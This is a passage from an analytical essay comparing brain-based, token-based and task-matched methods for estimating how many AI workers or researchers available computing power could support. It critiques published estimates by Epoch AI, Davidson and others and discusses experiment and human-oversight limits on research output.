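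This median is only 60 times the brain-based count (or 70 times if that count is rounded to 100,000), not around 500 times, as Epoch AI wrote. In the abstract of its article, Epoch AI puts the workforce in the "tens of millions", so the 500 may come from an earlier result of about 50 million. Epoch AI may instead have compared the brain-based count with the mean of its distribution rather than the median. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 7 million and the published interval's width, its mean is about 53 million, which is roughly 500 times 100,000.

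The ratio of 60 drops to 20 if the brains also work eight-hour days. With equal hours, the thinking-rate count gives a ratio of 230. This is lower than the 600 in the reference case because 10^25 FLOP spread over 19 trillion tokens is 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, more than twice the figure used in the reference case.

As in the reference case, utilization cancels out of these ratios because both counts start from the same useful operations. The cancellation is imperfect here because part of the token estimate comes from message counts, which don't depend on utilization. Counting one brain per H100 would ignore utilization and give OpenAI 480,000 brains, four times Epoch AI's figure.

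The count based on METR's tasks is probably too low. The compute-based calculation assumes the full 2 FLOP per active parameter for each of OpenAI's daily tokens, but METR's token totals may consist mostly of cached input, which takes less computation. If 85 percent of METR's tokens were cached, the comparable range would be 16 to 160 million workers.

By either method, OpenAI's full inference capacity could run the equivalent of far more people than the leading AI companies employ. Epoch AI's median gives 7 million and the brain anchor gives 350,000, while Epoch AI puts the companies' combined staff at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. But OpenAI needs most of its chips for customers. To run the equivalent of 10,000 people, it would have to set aside 0.14 percent of its inference capacity by Epoch AI's median and 2.9 percent by the brain anchor. The methods disagree about whether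 OpenAI's AI workforce would outnumber the companies' human staff only if it devotes a share between those two figures.

Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work, so a count of AI researchers should also use figures from research. Take the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and suppose that half of them run models at 10 percent utilization. They then perform 1.5 × 10^25 useful operations a day:

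| Estimate of an hour's work | FLOP per hour | Eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking rate, reference case | 6 × 10^15 | 310 million |
| Well-defined software and office tasks | 10^16 to 10^17 | 19 to 190 million |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with caching | 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 to 3.8 million |
| Brain anchor | 3.6 × 10^18 | 520,000 |

The figure in the NanoGPT row is the closest of these to a count of AI researchers, and it is only three to seven times the brain-based figure. But it covers only one kind of research, in which every idea is scored with a short test.

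### Earlier counts based on training runs

Before outsiders had good estimates of AI companies' chips, they often assumed that a developer could run a model on the same hardware that had trained it. Tom Davidson used this assumption to count copies of GPT-4:

3 × 10^25 FLOP of training ÷ 115 days ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

3 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second

3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second per person = 300,000 copies

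The brain anchor would have given 3,000 AI researchers. Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation. He assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and ten times as much training data, which multiplies the training computation by 100 but the computation per token by only 10. This implied that GPT-5 would have 5 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate of 50 to 300 billion active parameters suggests that he overestimated the computation per token by a factor of 17 to 100.

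The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* extends this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. For each year up to the mid-2030s, it takes the largest training run that Epoch AI's projections allow and assumes that the run lasts 100 days. For 2030, this gives 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The essay then estimates how many AGIs that hardware could run:

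| Assumption | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token grows in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain | 22 million |
| Chips generate tokens at GPT-4's speed on an H100, slowed for a model 100 times larger | 20 to 225 million |
| Cost per token stays flat | 6 to 70 billion |

The ranges depend on whether one AGI means text at typing speed, about 1.2 tokens per second, or at Davidson's rate, which the essay reads as 10 words or 13.3 tokens per second. (The essay gives only the lower figure in the last row. The upper one follows from its typing speed.)

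The brain-based count is lower than most, but not all, of the token-based counts. In the table's first row, a model in 2030 uses 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP per token, a million times as much as in the reference case. Producing text at reading speed then takes more than 10^18 FLOP/s, as much as a thousand brains. The essay calls this its least appealing approach, and developers' success in keeping active parameters low supports that judgment. At reading speed, the token method gives the larger count only if a token takes less than about 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP, which corresponds to 95 trillion active parameters.

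*Counting AGIs* also tries to correct for how much a model achieves with each token, but its formula has the correction upside down:

compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token) = AGI population

In the essay's own example, a model with capabilities per token of 0.001 needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person. Its inference per AGI should therefore rise a thousandfold and the population should fall. The formula as written would raise the population from 22 million to 22 billion. The correct version divides by the capability term:

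compute ÷ (inference per AGI ÷ capabilities per token) = AGI population

The essay's table adjusts the results in the right direction, so the mistake is only in the formula. But the table also applies the correction to the brain-based count, which is a problem because that count contains no tokens. A tenfold discount there would have to stand for something else, such as inefficient software.

The essay's average estimate across all methods and years is 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. Neither average describes a particular year, and both depend on how many estimates each method contributed.

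### Economic and takeoff models

Models of AI's economic effects need a cost per worker too. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, that cost depends on the task. The model ranks all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. With the default settings, a worker on the task at position i needs at least this much computation:

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year

The figure for the easiest task comes from an early neural network for reading characters, which used about a million FLOP per character. The figure for the hardest task, 10^24 FLOP per worker per year, is the brain anchor multiplied by 30. GATE's default for the world's total runtime computation at the start of 2025 is 10^28 FLOP per year. That would support 10,000 workers on the hardest task, about 300 million on a task halfway along the scale, or 10 trillion on the easiest.

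So only the top of the scale depends directly on the brain. Halfway along the scale, a worker needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP per year. The task-matched figure for routine software work is 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP per hour, or 2 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 over 2,000 working hours, so GATE's middle tasks need about as much computation as real agents use. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the model interpolates between two rough endpoints, each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

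Other parts of GATE can change the computation needed per worker even more than the brain figure does. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, an existing model can do it with 100 times the minimum runtime computation, and this multiplier can reach 100,000. GATE also measures computation in "effective" FLOP, so better software reduces the number of real operations needed. With software 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, the default limit in GATE's parameter table, even the hardest task would take about 3 × 10^12 real FLOP/s per worker, far below the brain anchor.

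How much the headcount matters to GATE's results depends on how many tasks AI can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so extra labor on one task can't fully make up for a shortage on another. If L is the labor on each task, relative to the amount before automation, then with the default settings:

effective labor = (average of L^−0.65 over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

If AI automates half of the tasks and people keep working on the rest, ten times as much labor on the automated half raises effective labor 2.1-fold, and a thousand times as much raises it 2.9-fold. The hundredfold increase in the AI workforce between those two cases therefore adds only about a third. Once AI can do every task, a hundredfold larger workforce provides a hundred times as much labor. The choice between brain-based and token-based costs therefore has its full effect only near complete automation, which is also where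 GATE relies on the brain anchor. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI advises using the model for qualitative patterns and warns that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable.

Davidson's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it, takes its runtime cost from the brain as well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. In one of his examples, an AGI runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as Cotra's brain-based central estimate, and 10^36 FLOP a year are available for AGIs that work on AI software:

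10^36 ÷ (3.2 × 10^7 seconds) ÷ 10^16 ≈ 3 trillion AGIs

The reference case's token-based estimate, about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, would give 6,000 times as many researchers. With trillions of researchers, something other than their number must limit progress, so the choice of method makes little difference at that stage. It matters more at the start because, as Davidson pointed out, the first systems able to do every task might take so much computation to run that there would be fewer of them than human workers.

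The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled AI companies' memory bandwidth in its 2025 scenario AI 2027, as Epoch AI notes. This suits language models working with long contexts. joshjob42, a commenter on Hacker News, reports that the scenario assumes people think at about 15 tokens per second, or 54,000 an hour. The commenter then imagines a model with 100 trillion active parameters, one for each synapse in a brain at the low end of Carlsmith's range:

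2 × 10^14 parameters × 15 tokens per second = 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That is within a factor of three of the brain anchor. Much of the gap between thinking-rate and brain-based headcounts therefore exists because the reference case's model has about a thousandth as many active parameters as a brain has synapses.

The AI Futures Project's later model relies less on converting computation into hours of human work. It calculates total coding labor from the fraction of coding that AI can automate, and the forecasters set one parameter so that the model matches their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. The starting point therefore depends on that estimated speedup instead of on counts of neurons or words. Projections for later years still depend on how the automatable fraction grows and on how companies divide their chips between running models and testing ideas.

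### Counts from 2026

Two estimates of the world's AI workforce are numerically close but count different things. In 2025, caseymilkweed combined the estimate of half an H100-hour per hour of expert labor with an estimated 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2024. If all of them ran models, they could supply 8 million hours of human work every hour, compared with roughly 1 billion human knowledge workers. 01.me's March 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million digital employees.

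But a digital employee in the 01.me count is an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week. That output may represent much more or much less than 40 hours of human work. Few agents write so steadily, because they often wait for programs to finish. The RE-Bench agents averaged 62,000 tokens per hour, so each would count as about a sixth of an employee by this definition. The blog post also treats input as nearly free on the grounds that caching works well, which is reasonable for long runs but not for work that keeps bringing in new documents.

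In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, published on October 2, 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that the chips companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers (135 million worked full-time in 2024). Whether those agents would do the work of that many people depends on how much each accomplishes in an hour.

Epoch AI has also changed how it measures chips. Its Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who updated a count of agents using FLOP/s alone would therefore get a result too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. The gap between the brain-based and token-based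 counts stays the same, because utilization cancels when both methods are applied to the same chips, but forecasters still need to account for utilization when they compare different years.

### Which method suits which purpose

The brain anchor is most useful for AI systems that don't exist yet, since they have no token counts, and especially for ones that may not be language models or use tokens at all. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level AGI needs. He contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AGI needs ridiculously little computation and with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that it needs orders of magnitude more than Byrnes expects.

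If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough computation for one worker, then OpenAI's chips in October 2025 could have supported at least 350,000 eight-hour workers with the right software, which nobody had. The true number could be much higher, because a worker might need less computation than that, so the brain-based headcount isn't a cautious estimate for someone worried about a sudden surge in AI labor. Someone planning to rely on that labor might get fewer workers than the estimate, since the first working systems may be less efficient than a brain.

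For tasks that current AI systems can already do, a task-matched count is better because it is based on completed work and needs no theory of the brain. But each kind of work needs its own figure. In the table, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 are equivalent to at least 19 million workers for routine tasks but at most 3.8 million for NanoGPT research. These counts can't be added together, because each assumes all the chips are doing that one kind of work. The figures also need frequent updating, since GPT-6 Astra needed a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor.

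Thinking rates work best for rough comparisons of speed. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces text at about 12 times Epoch AI's rate for human thought, but how quickly it finishes a job also depends on how many tokens the job takes. If an hour of human work takes between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, all written in sequence, the model needs between 17 minutes and almost three hours to do it. Headcounts leave out speed entirely. One agent that works ten times as fast as a person supplies the same number of hours as ten agents that work at a person's pace, but only the fast agent can finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

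### From headcount to research output

Even an accurate count of AI researchers would not measure how much research they produce. In AI research, ideas need testing, and the tests use the same kind of chips as the researchers. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents used 35 to 45 H100-hours of experiments for each hour of human work they matched. Suppose that OpenAI reserves the other half of its chips at the end of 2025 for experiments:

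870,000 chips × 24 hours ≈ 21 million H100-hours per day

40 H100-hours × 8 hours of work = 320 H100-hours per researcher per day

21 million ÷ 320 ≈ 65,000 researchers

The chips for running models could support between 1.3 and 3.8 million such researchers, or 520,000 by the brain anchor, so most of them would have no chips for their experiments. The limit may be higher than 65,000, because METR thinks its agents experimented wastefully. But it could also be lower, because many experiments at AI companies are far larger than a two-minute training run on eight chips.

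Outside computing, experiments can take even longer, and adding AI biologists doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by the end of the decade, the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* identifies the rate at which scientists can run experiments as the most likely limit on automating chip research, robotics and biomedicine.

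Human decisions are another limit, because more chips would add agents but would not give people more time to direct them. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, regularly ran many agents in parallel for a combined 60-plus hours a day. That matches the working hours of seven or eight full-time assistants. But someone who directs 60 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day has only 8 minutes to plan and check each hour of it.

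The same arithmetic applies to whole research projects. If people must still do a tenth of the work, neither 350,000 agents nor 80 million can speed up a project more than tenfold, even if they do the rest instantly.

Finally, a larger research workforce makes progress faster, but less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the best ideas tend to get tried first. For software research, GATE's creators start from a study of the chess program Stockfish, in which the rate of improvement rose roughly with the 0.4th power of the amount of labor. If the same held for AI research:

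60^0.4 ≈ 5

600^0.4 ≈ 13

A 600-fold disagreement about headcount would then be a 13-fold disagreement about the speed of progress, which is still large enough to matter for takeoff forecasts. But one chess program is weak evidence for the exponent, and a shortage of chips for experiments would shrink the difference in speed.
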